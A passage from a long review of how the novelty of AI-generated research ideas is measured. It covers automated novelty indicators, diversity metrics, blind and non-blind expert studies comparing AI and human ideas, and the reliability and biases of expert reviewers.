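| Add a paraphrase of the paper | Fall | 99% | 97% |
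| Scatter a quarter of its claims, reworded, across other papers | Fall | 66% | 53% |
| Remove the works it cites | Rise | 59% | 79% |
| Replace the pool with one from a distant field | Rise | 100% | 99% |
| Replace the newest earlier papers with papers published afterward | Fall | 42% | 36% |

Both measures detect copies almost perfectly, including paraphrases within the same field. They do much worse when the old content comes from several papers, because no single paper is then close to the one being tested. Comparing proposals claim by claim, as Liu and colleagues do, is one way to address this weakness.

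Liu and Zhai did not test nonsense, but two of their results are relevant. Nearly every paper scored as more novel against a pool from a distant field. This is correct, but it also means that text unrelated to the pool will score high. RND cannot separate unusual text from absurd text once both reach its maximum score of 100, and most of its failures to score a paper higher against a distant pool than a nearby one were ties at that maximum.

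The other result comes from comparing papers with work published after them. An idea should look less new against later work, because other researchers have had time to take it up. For 75% of papers, the closest-paper score was higher against this later work than against the full pool of earlier work. Liu and Zhai suggest that the measures respond more to the language of a period than to its ideas.

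The closest-paper score also did poorly on real disputes about novelty. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which a conference reviewer had named an earlier work that undercut a paper's novelty. Adding that work to the comparison pool lowered the paper's score in only 25% of cases, because the named work was typically only the eighth-closest paper and so didn't change the distance to the closest one.

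### Matching 41,000 experts

The other way to test an indicator is to compare it with human ratings. In *State of the Art of Novelty Indicators*, Shibayama, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge that most attempts have relied on weak substitutes for novelty and that the indicators' validity remains "elusive".

The largest attempt so far is a competition led by the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex and the research institute RAND Europe. *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project...* (Anajama, 2026) reports that over 41,000 experts assessed 37,480 recent papers from all disciplines. The organizers did not define novelty in advance, so experts could credit a new theory, method, dataset, discovery or combination. In this respect the design resembles Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique.

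Demes (2026) adds in *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?* that the papers were a random sample from OpenAlex and that the experts received the full texts. Thirty teams then predicted the ratings without seeing them, and the evaluators did not know which team made which predictions. Under the rules of the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge, the £300,000 prize went to the indicator that best replicated the experts' ratings.

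A team from the Jülich research center in Germany won in June 2026 with LENS, which uses a language model instead of a formula. The model reads the paper and some of the works it cites, reconstructs what the field knew at the time, and collects arguments for and against the paper's novelty. It then gives a score from 0 to 100, an uncertainty range and a written justification. In *AI identifies scientific novelty* (2026), a team member explains that they looked for a contribution to scientific progress and did not equate novelty with dissimilarity. Their definition is therefore close to what this reference calls value.

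LENS came closest to the experts, but the announcements give no figure for how close any entry came. Jülich's announcement mentions 100,000 papers, but RAND Europe's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge* puts the corpus at close to 38,000. Jülich's also reports that LENS came first on every criterion, while Demes reports first place on most. Ben Steyn of the UK government's Metascience Unit, which commissioned the competition, said that a computer can detect the experts' consensus more reliably than a given human can. That is plausible because individual ratings are noisy, but first place among 30 entries does not show that LENS agreed strongly with the experts.

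The ratings may also reflect more than novelty. Liu and Zhai examined papers that reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had unanimously rated very high or very low for technical novelty. These ratings matched acceptance decisions for 93.5% of the papers. Most indicators they tried had almost no correlation with the ratings. One based on a language model had a correlation of 0.69, but this disappeared when they looked only at accepted papers. The overall correlation also stayed the same when they replaced each paper's related literature with another paper's. The model had probably responded to apparent quality. An indicator could do well on the SPRU ratings for the same reason if those experts also gave better papers higher novelty scores.

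Language models may also respond to a paper's claims about itself. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, analyzed 99,245 articles and found that ChatGPT gave higher scores for quality to abstracts with phrases that claim novelty. In 30 of 34 subject areas, the difference was larger for originality than for significance or rigor. The phrases did not necessarily cause the higher scores, because papers that claim to be new may be newer on average. But an idea generator can easily add such phrases.

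Demes notes that the developers have validated LENS only on journal articles. A research idea has no results and often no references, so nobody yet knows how well the method would rank ideas.

### Diversity and duplication

A generator that produces hundreds of ideas also needs a measure of how much they differ from one another. Evaluators use several:

- **Duplication rate** is the share of ideas that lie within a chosen distance of an earlier idea in the set.
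- **Average pairwise distance** is the mean distance over all pairs of ideas.
- **Normalized entropy** measures how evenly the ideas spread over k types. If p is the share of each type, it equals −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ k. It is 1 when all types are equally common and 0 when every idea is of one type.
- **Total variation distance** compares two sets. If p and q are the shares of each type in the two sets, it equals ½ Σ |p − q|, the share of one set that would have to change type to match the other.

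Suppose human ideas are spread evenly over four types, while a model's shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The model's normalized entropy is 1.36 / 2 = 0.68, against 1 for the humans. The total variation distance is ½ (0.45 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.45, so 45% of the model's ideas would have to change type to match the human distribution.

Average pairwise distance can hide duplication. A set with 50 copies each of two very different ideas, 0.8 apart, has an average distance of 0.40, which looks reasonable even though the set's duplication rate is 98%.

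### Models that build the same bridges

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared the types of ideas that people and models produce. They started from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea and identified four to eight earlier works that probably led to it. Nine models then received the titles and abstracts of those works, and each proposed an idea. Another model classified every idea by motivation and method, with seven categories for each.

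| | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation is to connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Normalized entropy of motivations | 0.93 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Normalized entropy of methods | 0.92 | 0.72–0.88 |

Measured by entropy, the human motivations were as varied as six equally common types, and the models' were as varied as three or four. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest model, would have needed a different motivation for 35% of its ideas to match the human distribution. People more often proposed a local change, such as replacing one component of a method. "Replace" was the main operation in 9.1% of human ideas but 0.9% of those from the two models the team examined more closely.

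When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reasoned at length before answering, its ideas moved further from the human distribution. The share that connected separate lines of work rose from 50% to 71%. Giving two models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts did not bring their ideas closer to the human distribution either.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The human ideas had survived experiments and peer review, while the models had one attempt each. The prompt also asked for gaps across a handful of papers, which encourages answers that connect them. Chen and colleagues tried other prompts and found the same preference, which weakens the objection about the prompt but not the first one. Human first drafts might contain more routine combinations than published papers do.

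Different models also produce similar ideas. Given the same earlier works, ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an average similarity of 0.83 (1 minus the cosine distance), higher than either model's similarity to the human idea (0.72 and 0.78). Liwei Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern outside science in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of language models' answers to open-ended requests. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most answers were versions of "time is a river" and many of the rest compared time to a weaver. Asking several models for ideas may therefore add less variety than it appears to.

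A system can produce ideas that are each unusual but very similar to one another. Suppose a generator proposes 50 studies that each apply software from a distant field to hive recordings, such as a detector for whale calls, heart murmurs or earthquakes. Each idea pairs journals that no bee paper has cited together, and each lies about 0.5 from the closest published paper. But the ideas lie only 0.1 from one another, because they share a problem, a motivation and a plan. Indicators that reward unusual combinations would give high scores to the kind of idea that the models in Chen and colleagues' study overproduced.

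An evaluator can expose the repetition by adding each idea to the pool after scoring it. The second hive study then has a neighbor at a distance of 0.1 and loses most of its score. The first keeps its full score only because it was scored first, so the evaluator still has to decide which of the 50 is worth pursuing.

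## Do experts find AI ideas more novel than human ones?

In 2024 Si and colleagues ran the first large blind comparison of AI and human ideas. The reviewers, who were specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI research that deals with text, rated the AI ideas as more novel. Newer studies have asked biologists, physicists and political scientists to judge AI ideas. Most of these studies asked about something other than novelty, such as whether an idea was interesting, and the largest included no human ideas for comparison.

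### How the Stanford study worked

The Stanford University team limited the study to prompting research, which looks for better ways to word and sequence prompts. Such projects need little computing power, so researchers could later carry out the ideas. The team recruited participants through professional chat groups, social media and a conference, and required each to have published at least one paper at a major AI venue.

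Forty-nine people, most of them PhD students, each wrote one idea within ten days. Each received $300, and the five whose ideas scored highest received another $1,000. They chose from seven topics: factuality (11 ideas), multilinguality (10), coding (9), uncertainty (6), safety (5), bias (4) and mathematics (4).

The team matched each human idea with one AI idea on the same topic from the generator described earlier, so differences in topic could not explain differences in scores. They also added a third set of 49 ideas from the same generator, which Chenglei Si chose by hand instead of using the language model's ranking. Only 17 of his 49 choices matched the model's.

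A language model first rewrote all the ideas in one style. Then 79 reviewers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing their source. Twenty-four of the reviewers had also written ideas, but nobody reviewed their own. Each idea received two to four reviews, for a total of 298. Reviews took 32 minutes on average. Eighty of them linked to an existing paper as evidence that an idea was not new.

### What the reviewers thought

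The table gives the average score for each set of ideas. The effect size is the difference between that average and the average for the human ideas, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a set.

| Quality | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the model | Effect size | AI ideas, chosen by Si | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 0.57 | 5.78 | 0.79 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 0.50 | 5.45 | 0.70 |
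| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | −0.17 | 6.41 | −0.09 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 0.32 | 5.57 | 0.44 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 0.11 | 5.32 | 0.52 |

The effect size for novelty is (5.62 − 4.86) / 1.33 = 0.57, which researchers usually call moderate. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen AI idea would score higher than a randomly chosen human idea about 66% of the time and lower about 34% of the time.

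Several reviews of the same idea are not independent, and some reviewers are more generous than others, so the team tested the result in three ways, treating each review, then each idea, and then each reviewer as a data point. The novelty gap was statistically significant every time. In the third test, 70 reviewers who had seen both kinds of ideas gave the AI ones 0.94 points more for novelty on average. The ideas the model selected had no other advantage that held up in all three tests, while those Si selected were also significantly more exciting in each. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real.

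Reviewers often disagreed about individual ideas. The team split each idea's reviewers into two halves, took the ideas that one half ranked in the top and bottom quarters, and checked whether the other half agreed. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% among reviewers at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 and 71.9% for papers about language models at ICLR in 2024, but those reviewers could read the results of finished experiments.

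Language models did no better as reviewers. The best of the five LLM judges the team tried agreed with the experts' average scores 53.3% of the time, and the reviewing program from The AI Scientist agreed 43.3% of the time.

Low agreement among reviewers makes any single idea's score unreliable, but it doesn't explain the novelty gap, because random disagreement tends to hide a difference between two groups. A shared bias could create one, for example if most reviewers took unfamiliar vocabulary as a sign of originality.

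In written comments, reviewers complained that AI ideas were vague about how to carry out the steps, used unsuitable datasets and made unrealistic assumptions. A vague idea may seem newer than it is, because overlap with earlier work often becomes visible only in the details. One AI idea required retraining a model with 176 billion parameters, although the team had instructed the generator to consider feasibility. Human ideas were better grounded but often made only small changes to known methods.

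### An ordinary human idea against a selected AI idea

The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. In a survey afterward, 37 of the 49 writers said they had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. They had spent 5.5 hours on it.

The generator, by contrast, wrote 28,000 short ideas across the seven topics. Filtering out near-duplicates left about 1,400, and the reviewers read the 49 that the model ranked highest, or about one in every 29 distinct ideas. This gave the generator an advantage similar to that of a person who writes 29 proposals and submits the best one.

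How much the selection helped depends on the quality of the ranking, which was poor. The ranking method agreed with the experts only 53.3% of the time. Si's choices improved the overall score by 0.49 points but novelty by only 0.16, so selection probably explains little of the novelty gap.

The quality of the human ideas is a more serious problem, since nobody knows how the same experts' best ideas would have scored. This matters less to someone deciding whether to ask a person or a program for an idea by next week, who would want to know how ordinary ideas compare. But the study cannot show whether the generator's ideas match the rare ones that change a field.

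Two smaller possible sources of bias remained. Even after rewriting, the AI proposals were about 30% longer than the human ones (1,186 words against 902). Si, who chose the third set of ideas and checked that the rewriting had preserved the human ones, had expected the AI ideas to win, while the two coauthors had expected no difference. Si's expectation is unlikely to have produced the main result, because the reviewers were blind and the model's own selection also won on novelty.

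A high novelty rating does not rule out copying. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi later found plagiarism in some AI-generated proposals. A high rating also does not show that an idea works. The Stanford team went on to have researchers carry out both AI and human ideas.

### Hypotheses for scientists' own papers

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, surveyed far more experts about a narrower task. They asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had proposed for puzzles in the scientists' own papers. A hypothesis predicts the answer to a research question, so it is only part of a research idea. The models did not choose the problem or plan the study.

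The survey worked as follows:

1. **Collecting papers.** The team gathered 121,640 preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for peer review, from after 2023. Of these, 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. They left out arXiv, a large preprint site, because training data often includes its papers and a model might have repeated the authors' hypotheses from memory.
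2. **Extracting puzzles.** OpenAI's o3-mini extracted each paper's central puzzle, its background and the authors' own hypotheses. The team discarded any puzzle or background that came too close to stating those hypotheses.
3. **Generating hypotheses.** Each of 26 models received the puzzle and background and proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had. Seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.
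4. **Rating.** Each scientist received five AI hypotheses on their own paper, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible. They rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue it.

The team invited 112,101 scientists, and 6,749 (about 6%) took part. After removing incomplete and careless answers, they had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 people. Participants resembled non-participants in age, output, citations and earlier use of AI in research, but the two groups may still have differed in their opinions of AI.

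All 26 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results describe systems well behind the best ones of late 2026.

### Few predictions of no effect

Bao and colleagues use the term "null hypothesis" to mean a prediction that an expected effect is absent. For example, a researcher might predict that the sound of a hive can't be used to forecast swarming. Such predictions can be valuable because they help other researchers decide what not to investigate.

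Authors proposed a null hypothesis in only 0.8% of papers, but all 26 models did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors predicted no effect, none of the models did. The gap remained when models received more of the paper or could search the web.

One possible cause is that journals publish few null results, so models see few of them in training. Another is that developers later train models to please users. Bao and colleagues found little support for this, because models without that later training did not consistently propose more null results. The human authors also had an advantage because they knew their field and often had early results, which may have shown them that an effect was missing.

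The team also analyzed 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts that reported no null findings had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This fits the survey result, but it does not show that researchers were taking hypotheses from language models, because they may instead have turned to questions with more data, where effects are easier to detect.

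People rarely propose null hypotheses either, so their absence from AI-generated ideas affects few papers directly. But a generator may almost never produce this kind of idea unless someone asks for it.

### Which models repeat one another

The non-reasoning models tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper, much as Jiang and colleagues found for metaphors about time. The reasoning models' hypotheses were more varied, and Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in variety between these and the human authors' hypotheses.

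This does not necessarily contradict Chen, Zhao and Cohan's finding that longer reasoning moved one small model's ideas further from the human distribution. Bao and colleagues measured how widely the hypotheses were spread in meaning, while Chen and colleagues measured how often each type of idea appeared. A set of ideas can be as spread out as the human set and still contain too many of one type. The tasks also differed, since Chen and colleagues gave models a handful of earlier papers to build on and Bao and colleagues gave them a specific puzzle.

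### What scientists were willing to pursue

Scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that they thought were likely to be true. Novelty also counted in a hypothesis's favor, but less than half as much. Among hypotheses rated by the same person, each extra point for probability was associated with 0.31 more points of willingness to pursue, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

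They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. The team measured resemblance with embeddings, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. When resemblance rose by 0.1, ratings changed by about:

- +0.34 points for probability
- +0.23 points for feasibility
- −0.32 points for novelty

Willingness to pursue rose by another 0.13 points even after the team accounted for those three ratings. Some of this preference is reasonable, because the scientists had usually tested their own hypotheses already, and a similar one was more likely to be true if the evidence had supported theirs. But willingness to pursue is a poor measure of novelty, since it favored the hypotheses that scientists found most familiar.

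Senior scientists were slightly less willing to pursue AI hypotheses, but did not rate them as less novel, feasible or probable. The least and most cited scientists in a field differed by 0.16 points on the nine-point scale. Ratings were lowest in the social sciences, also by a small margin. Bao and colleagues interpret this as a possible sign that models struggle in fields with many competing theories.

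### No human hypotheses to compare

The scientists did not rate any of their own hypotheses, and they knew that AI had written every hypothesis they rated. The survey therefore cannot show whether AI hypotheses are more or less novel than human ones. A low average rating could mean that the hypotheses were weak, that the scientists rated strictly, or that they distrusted AI. Comparisons between AI hypotheses are safer, because the scientists knew that all of them came from AI.

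A blind version would need different experts, since authors would recognize their own hypotheses.

The definition of novelty was also narrow. Scientists rated how far a hypothesis went beyond the puzzle and background the model had received, so a hypothesis could score well even if somebody had published it years earlier in a paper the background did not mention.

Choosing the five most different hypotheses for each paper may also have affected the averages. It spared scientists from rating near-copies, but it probably favored unusual hypotheses over those most models would suggest.

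### How LLM judges compared with the scientists

Bao and colleagues used 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists to check whether language models would give similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web, received the same instructions as the scientists. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality.

The models placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while scientists often gave very low scores. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely helped.

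Two of the judges also rated the authors' own hypotheses. Both found the AI hypotheses more novel:

| Judge | AI hypotheses | Authors' hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 7.30 | 6.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.67 | 4.36 |

Bao and colleagues point out that none of their expert ratings support this preference, but the scientists never scored the human hypotheses, so the ratings don't contradict it either. The Stanford reviewers also found AI ideas more novel, and they did not know which ideas came from AI. The judges may be biased toward AI text, but this comparison cannot show that they are.

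The team then trained a judge of its own, based on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. They used pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. The model learned to give each hypothesis a score s, so that the scores predicted which of two hypotheses the scientist would rate higher:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Researchers call a model trained this way a reward model.

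The version trained on biology picked the more novel hypothesis in 69% of pairs it had not seen, and the social science version did so in 64%. A single version for all fields reached 62% to 63%. When Bao and colleagues asked o4-mini Deep Research which of two hypotheses was more novel, it was right 61% of the time, so the special training improved accuracy only slightly in some fields. But the models without this training changed their answers when the team reworded the question without changing its meaning.

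Bao and colleagues emphasize that their models exceed the 61.0% agreement they found between reviewers at 46 conferences. The comparison is loose because the reviewers were different people judging finished papers, while the reward model predicted one scientist's preferences among short hypotheses. The model also learned what scientists currently like, including any preference for familiar ideas.

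### Interesting to senior scientists

Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, asked scientists with more experience choosing projects. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study on November 9, 2026, according to its entry in an online index of new research (Frontier, 2026).

The SciMuse system uses a map of 123,128 scientific concepts. The map links two concepts if any of 58 million papers mentions both in its title or abstract. SciMuse picks one concept from each of two researchers' recent work and prompts GPT-4 to suggest a surprising project that the researchers could do together.

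The judges were 110 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a German research organization, and all but six worked in the natural sciences. Each rated 48 project ideas from 1 to 5 for how interesting they were, and each idea paired the judge with an unnamed colleague. "Interesting" meant worth further thought, so a high rating doesn't show that an idea was very new, and a novel idea could get a low rating for being too obscure.

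The group leaders rated 4,451 ideas. The average score was 2.40, and the most common was 1, which 37% of the ideas received. Another 24.9% received a 4 or 5.

The map of concepts did not help. Gu and Krenn compared three ways of prompting GPT-4, and these shares of the ideas received a 4 or 5:

- 26.2% when GPT-4 saw only the titles of the two researchers' papers
- 25.2% when it also received a random pair of concepts
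- 23.3% when it received a pair that another program expected to attract many citations

The raters also preferred projects with colleagues whose work was close to their own. They may have disliked ideas that combined distant topics, but because every idea had to involve the rater's own field, those ideas were also less relevant to them. The study cannot separate the two explanations.

In a smaller test that included human ideas, seven experienced PhD students wrote 148 ideas from the same kind of material the models received, and six group leaders in physics-related fields rated them without knowing the source.

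| Source | Ideas | Average interest | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD students | 148 | 2.47 | 29.1% |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 2.50 | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 160 | 2.58 | 32.5% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but that does not show that the sources were equally good. Given the uncertainties Gu and Krenn report, GPT-5.2's true share of interesting ideas could be anywhere from about 7 percentage points below the students' to 14 points above. The students also had only ten minutes per idea and no internet, while the models could use everything they had learned in training.

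Gu and Krenn also tried to predict which of the ideas built on concept pairs would receive a 4 or 5. Given one idea that had received such a score and one that had not, GPT-4o ranked the higher-scoring one first 67% of the time. A small neural network did so 63% of the time using only facts about each idea's two concepts, such as how often papers cite work on them. A group leader's interest therefore depended partly on the subject, regardless of what the model proposed to do with it.

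### Better designs, weaker questions

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, used a much harder human standard. Their test, SnyderBench, compares AI proposals with highly cited papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics and one of Hall's former advisers.

Nineteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, each wrote 15 proposals for a study of cause and effect in American politics. To show the models what good work looks like, Hall and Myers gave them summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers. PhD candidates in the field and LLM judges then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. They answered two questions about each pair:

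- Which design would answer its own research question more convincingly?
- Which study would teach us more about something important, assuming that nobody knew the answer yet?

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's in only 9% of comparisons. Early models often proposed simply comparing states that had adopted a policy with those that had not, although the two groups usually differ in many other ways. Almost all the models released since January 2026 beat Snyder's designs in most comparisons. These models instead looked for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule decides who is affected by a policy.

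This is a large improvement, but the comparison favors the models in one respect. A proposal can assume that the data exist and that the natural experiment is as clean as it sounds, whereas Snyder's papers, many of them decades old, were limited to the data available at the time.

The models mostly lost on the second question. Graders found their research questions much less valuable than Snyder's, even when the designs were excellent.

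Hall and Myers are unsure what to conclude, because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. They suggest that the quality of a political science question may not be defined clearly enough for AI to aim at. But if the graders had been choosing at random, the models would have won about half the time. The lopsided result suggests that graders shared some preference for Snyder's questions, even if they disagreed about particular pairs. That preference might reflect the questions' importance or their resemblance to those the field already studies.

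### Why the results differ

The four studies contradict one another less than their headlines suggest, because each asked a different question.

| Study | Field | What the judges rated | Judges | Human comparison | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | NLP | Novelty and four other scores | 79 researchers, blind | One idea each from 49 researchers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Bao and colleagues | Mostly biology and medicine | Novelty, feasibility, probability, willingness to pursue | 5,259 authors of the papers, not blind | None | Models from 2025 |
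| Gu and Krenn | Mostly natural sciences | Interest | 110 group leaders; six in the blind comparison | 148 ideas by seven PhD students | GPT-5.2 |
| Hall and Myers | American politics | Design and contribution | PhD candidates and LLM judges, blind | Highly cited papers by one scholar | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The studies differ most in the human work they compare AI ideas with. AI ideas did well against proposals that researchers wrote on request, and about as well as ideas that students wrote in ten minutes. Their research questions did badly against those in a leading scholar's published work. The same model could produce all of these results if its questions are about as good as a researcher's ordinary ones but not as good as the best.

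How much judges value novelty may also depend on their role. In the Stanford study, a reviewer's overall score rose strongly with novelty. In Bao and colleagues' survey, novelty had much less influence than probability. The Stanford reviewers were scoring other people's proposals on a form modeled on those of conferences, which reward originality. The scientists in the survey were saying what they would spend their own time on, so they had more to lose if an idea failed. The two statistics are not directly comparable, but the difference in roles would produce this pattern. An AI idea could therefore score highly for originality even if no scientist wanted to work on it.

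The studies also differed in how much the models had to invent. The Stanford generator was given a broad topic and had to find both a problem and a method. Bao and colleagues supplied the problem, so their models could not lose points for choosing a dull one. SnyderBench left the choice of question almost entirely open, and the models did worst there.

The effect of the research field is harder to judge, because no study compared AI and human ideas in the same way across several fields. Prompting research may be unusually favorable to AI, because a new method can be a new sequence of instructions, which a language model can easily invent. The reviewers did not have to see the method work. In biology, a new hypothesis also has to fit what is known about cells and organisms.

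Newer models have improved more at some tasks than at others. In SnyderBench, designs improved sharply in 2026, but the choice of questions remained weak. In Gu and Krenn's small test, GPT-5.2's ideas were not significantly more interesting than GPT-4's, although GPT-5.2 is far better at most other tasks. None of the four studies had experts compare the novelty of human ideas with that of ideas from a model released in 2026, so the Stanford result for a 2024 model remains the most direct evidence.

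## How far can expert judges be trusted?

Expert ratings contain two kinds of error. Random error makes two experts give the same idea different scores, and averaging more ratings reduces it. Bias pushes most experts in the same direction, so adding experts does not remove it. Researchers have measured both in reviews of conference papers and grant applications. In August 2026 a team from Anthropic published a test of AI judges that tries to remove much of the random error from its expert labels.

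### Reliability and its ceiling

Reliability, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from what the raters agree on. The rest comes from individual raters, including their tastes, moods and mistakes. If two experts rate the same ideas independently, the correlation between their scores estimates the reliability of a single rating.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings, where r is the reliability of one:

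reliability of the average = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

If r is 0.3, the average of four ratings has a reliability of 1.2 / 1.9 = 0.63. Reliability also limits how closely any automated judge can match a panel's ratings. Even a perfect judge, which gave each idea the average score from an infinitely large panel of experts, would correlate with a real panel's ratings only at the square root of that panel's reliability, because the real ratings contain noise.

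| Experts per idea | Reliability of their average | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

A judge can exceed this ceiling only by learning the habits of the particular people on the panel.

A judge's correlation with experts means little unless we know how reliable the experts' ratings are. In Bao and colleagues' survey, no language model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. If a single scientist's rating had a reliability of 0.3, a correlation of 0.35 would imply a correlation of 0.35 / √0.3 = 0.64 with the opinion scientists share, and the model would predict a scientist's rating slightly better than a second scientist could. If the reliability were 0.6, the implied correlation would be only 0.45.

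A bias that experts share also raises their measured reliability. If every expert on a panel dislikes ideas from outside the field, an AI judge could approach the ceiling set by expert agreement by copying that dislike.

### The NeurIPS experiments

The best-known measurements of random error in reviewing come from NeurIPS. The 2014 conference received 1,678 submissions, according to Lawrence (2021), in *A Retrospective on the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*. Neil Lawrence and Corinna Cortes, who chaired the program, sent 170 of them to two separate committees, each with half of the reviewers. To be fair to the authors, the conference accepted any paper that either committee wanted. Four papers dropped out before review, and *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) gives the results for the other 166:

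| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepted** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejected** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Even if they had chosen at random, at the same acceptance rates, they would have disagreed on only about 39%, because both rejected most papers. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that committee 1 accepted, or 49%, compared with about 73% if it had chosen at random.

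The correlation between the two sets of decisions was 0.33. Individual scores are probably more reliable than the decisions, because a yes-or-no decision turns a tiny difference between two borderline papers into a complete disagreement. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) estimated that half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective. If reviewers shared the other half, the reliability was about 0.5 for a single score and 0.75 for an average of three.

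NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times larger than in 2014, by having two committees review a random 10% of papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) estimated that a second round of reviewing would change about half of the list of accepted papers, as in 2014. They also concluded that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices, and asking experts to pick the best three ideas out of hundreds is far more selective than NeurIPS.

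Cortes and Lawrence followed the 2014 papers for seven years. Reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but higher scores did go with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Part of this contrast may be statistical, since accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which weakens any correlation. Citations are also an imperfect measure of merit. But if the pattern holds for ideas, expert panels are better at discarding weak proposals than at finding exceptional ones.

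Agreement was lower still among the Stanford reviewers, who had only proposals to go on.

### Biases that averaging leaves in place

In the best-known experiment on bias against novelty, Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl (2016) had 142 medical researchers each score 15 real grant proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, without knowing who had written them. The team measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its subject keywords had never appeared together in earlier papers. The researchers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own specialty.

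The second result is stronger than the first. Reviewers were randomly assigned to proposals, so the team could compare the scores that near and distant experts gave to the same proposal. The first result is weaker because the novel proposals may have been worse on average.

If AI ideas are more novel than human ones, a penalty on novelty would lower their scores for overall quality, but it could not explain why the Stanford reviewers gave them higher scores for novelty itself. Experts' tendency to judge proposals in their own specialty more harshly mostly cancels out when the same experts judge human and AI ideas on the same topics. It would favor AI if the human ideas came from the judges' own specialty and the AI ideas ranged more widely. A bee specialist may also find more faults in every proposal on bees and still prefer those that resemble their own, as the scientists in Bao and colleagues'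 survey did.

Jennifer Mueller, Shimul Melwani and Jack Goncalo (2012) investigated why people reject creative ideas while claiming to want them. In one experiment, some participants wrote an essay arguing that every problem has only one correct solution, and others argued that problems have several. Everyone then rated an idea for a running shoe whose fabric adjusts its own thickness to keep the foot cool. The first group, whom the essay had made less tolerant of uncertainty, rated the shoe as less creative. The participants were not experts and the shoe was not a research proposal, so the result is only suggestive. If expert judges share this bias, it would work against stranger ideas, probably most strongly when the judges have to commit money or time.

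Polish is more likely to help AI proposals, because language models write fluently and at length. At the NeurIPS conference in 2022, Alexander Goldberg and colleagues lengthened paper reviews without adding anything useful, then asked people to rate the quality of either the original or the padded version. The padded reviews scored about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. A similar preference for length could have helped the AI proposals in the Stanford study, which were still longer than the human ones after rewriting.

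People tend to rate a text lower when they believe AI wrote it. Tiffany Zhu and colleagues found that readers could not tell AI texts from human ones, but preferred whichever was labeled "human", even when the researchers had swapped the labels. In 16 experiments on creative writing with more than 27,000 people, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans found that ratings fell by about 6% on average when readers believed AI had written the text. Neither team studied scientists judging research. If scientists react the same way, studies that disclose the source understate the quality of AI ideas, and blind studies avoid this problem only if the judges cannot guess which ideas came from AI.

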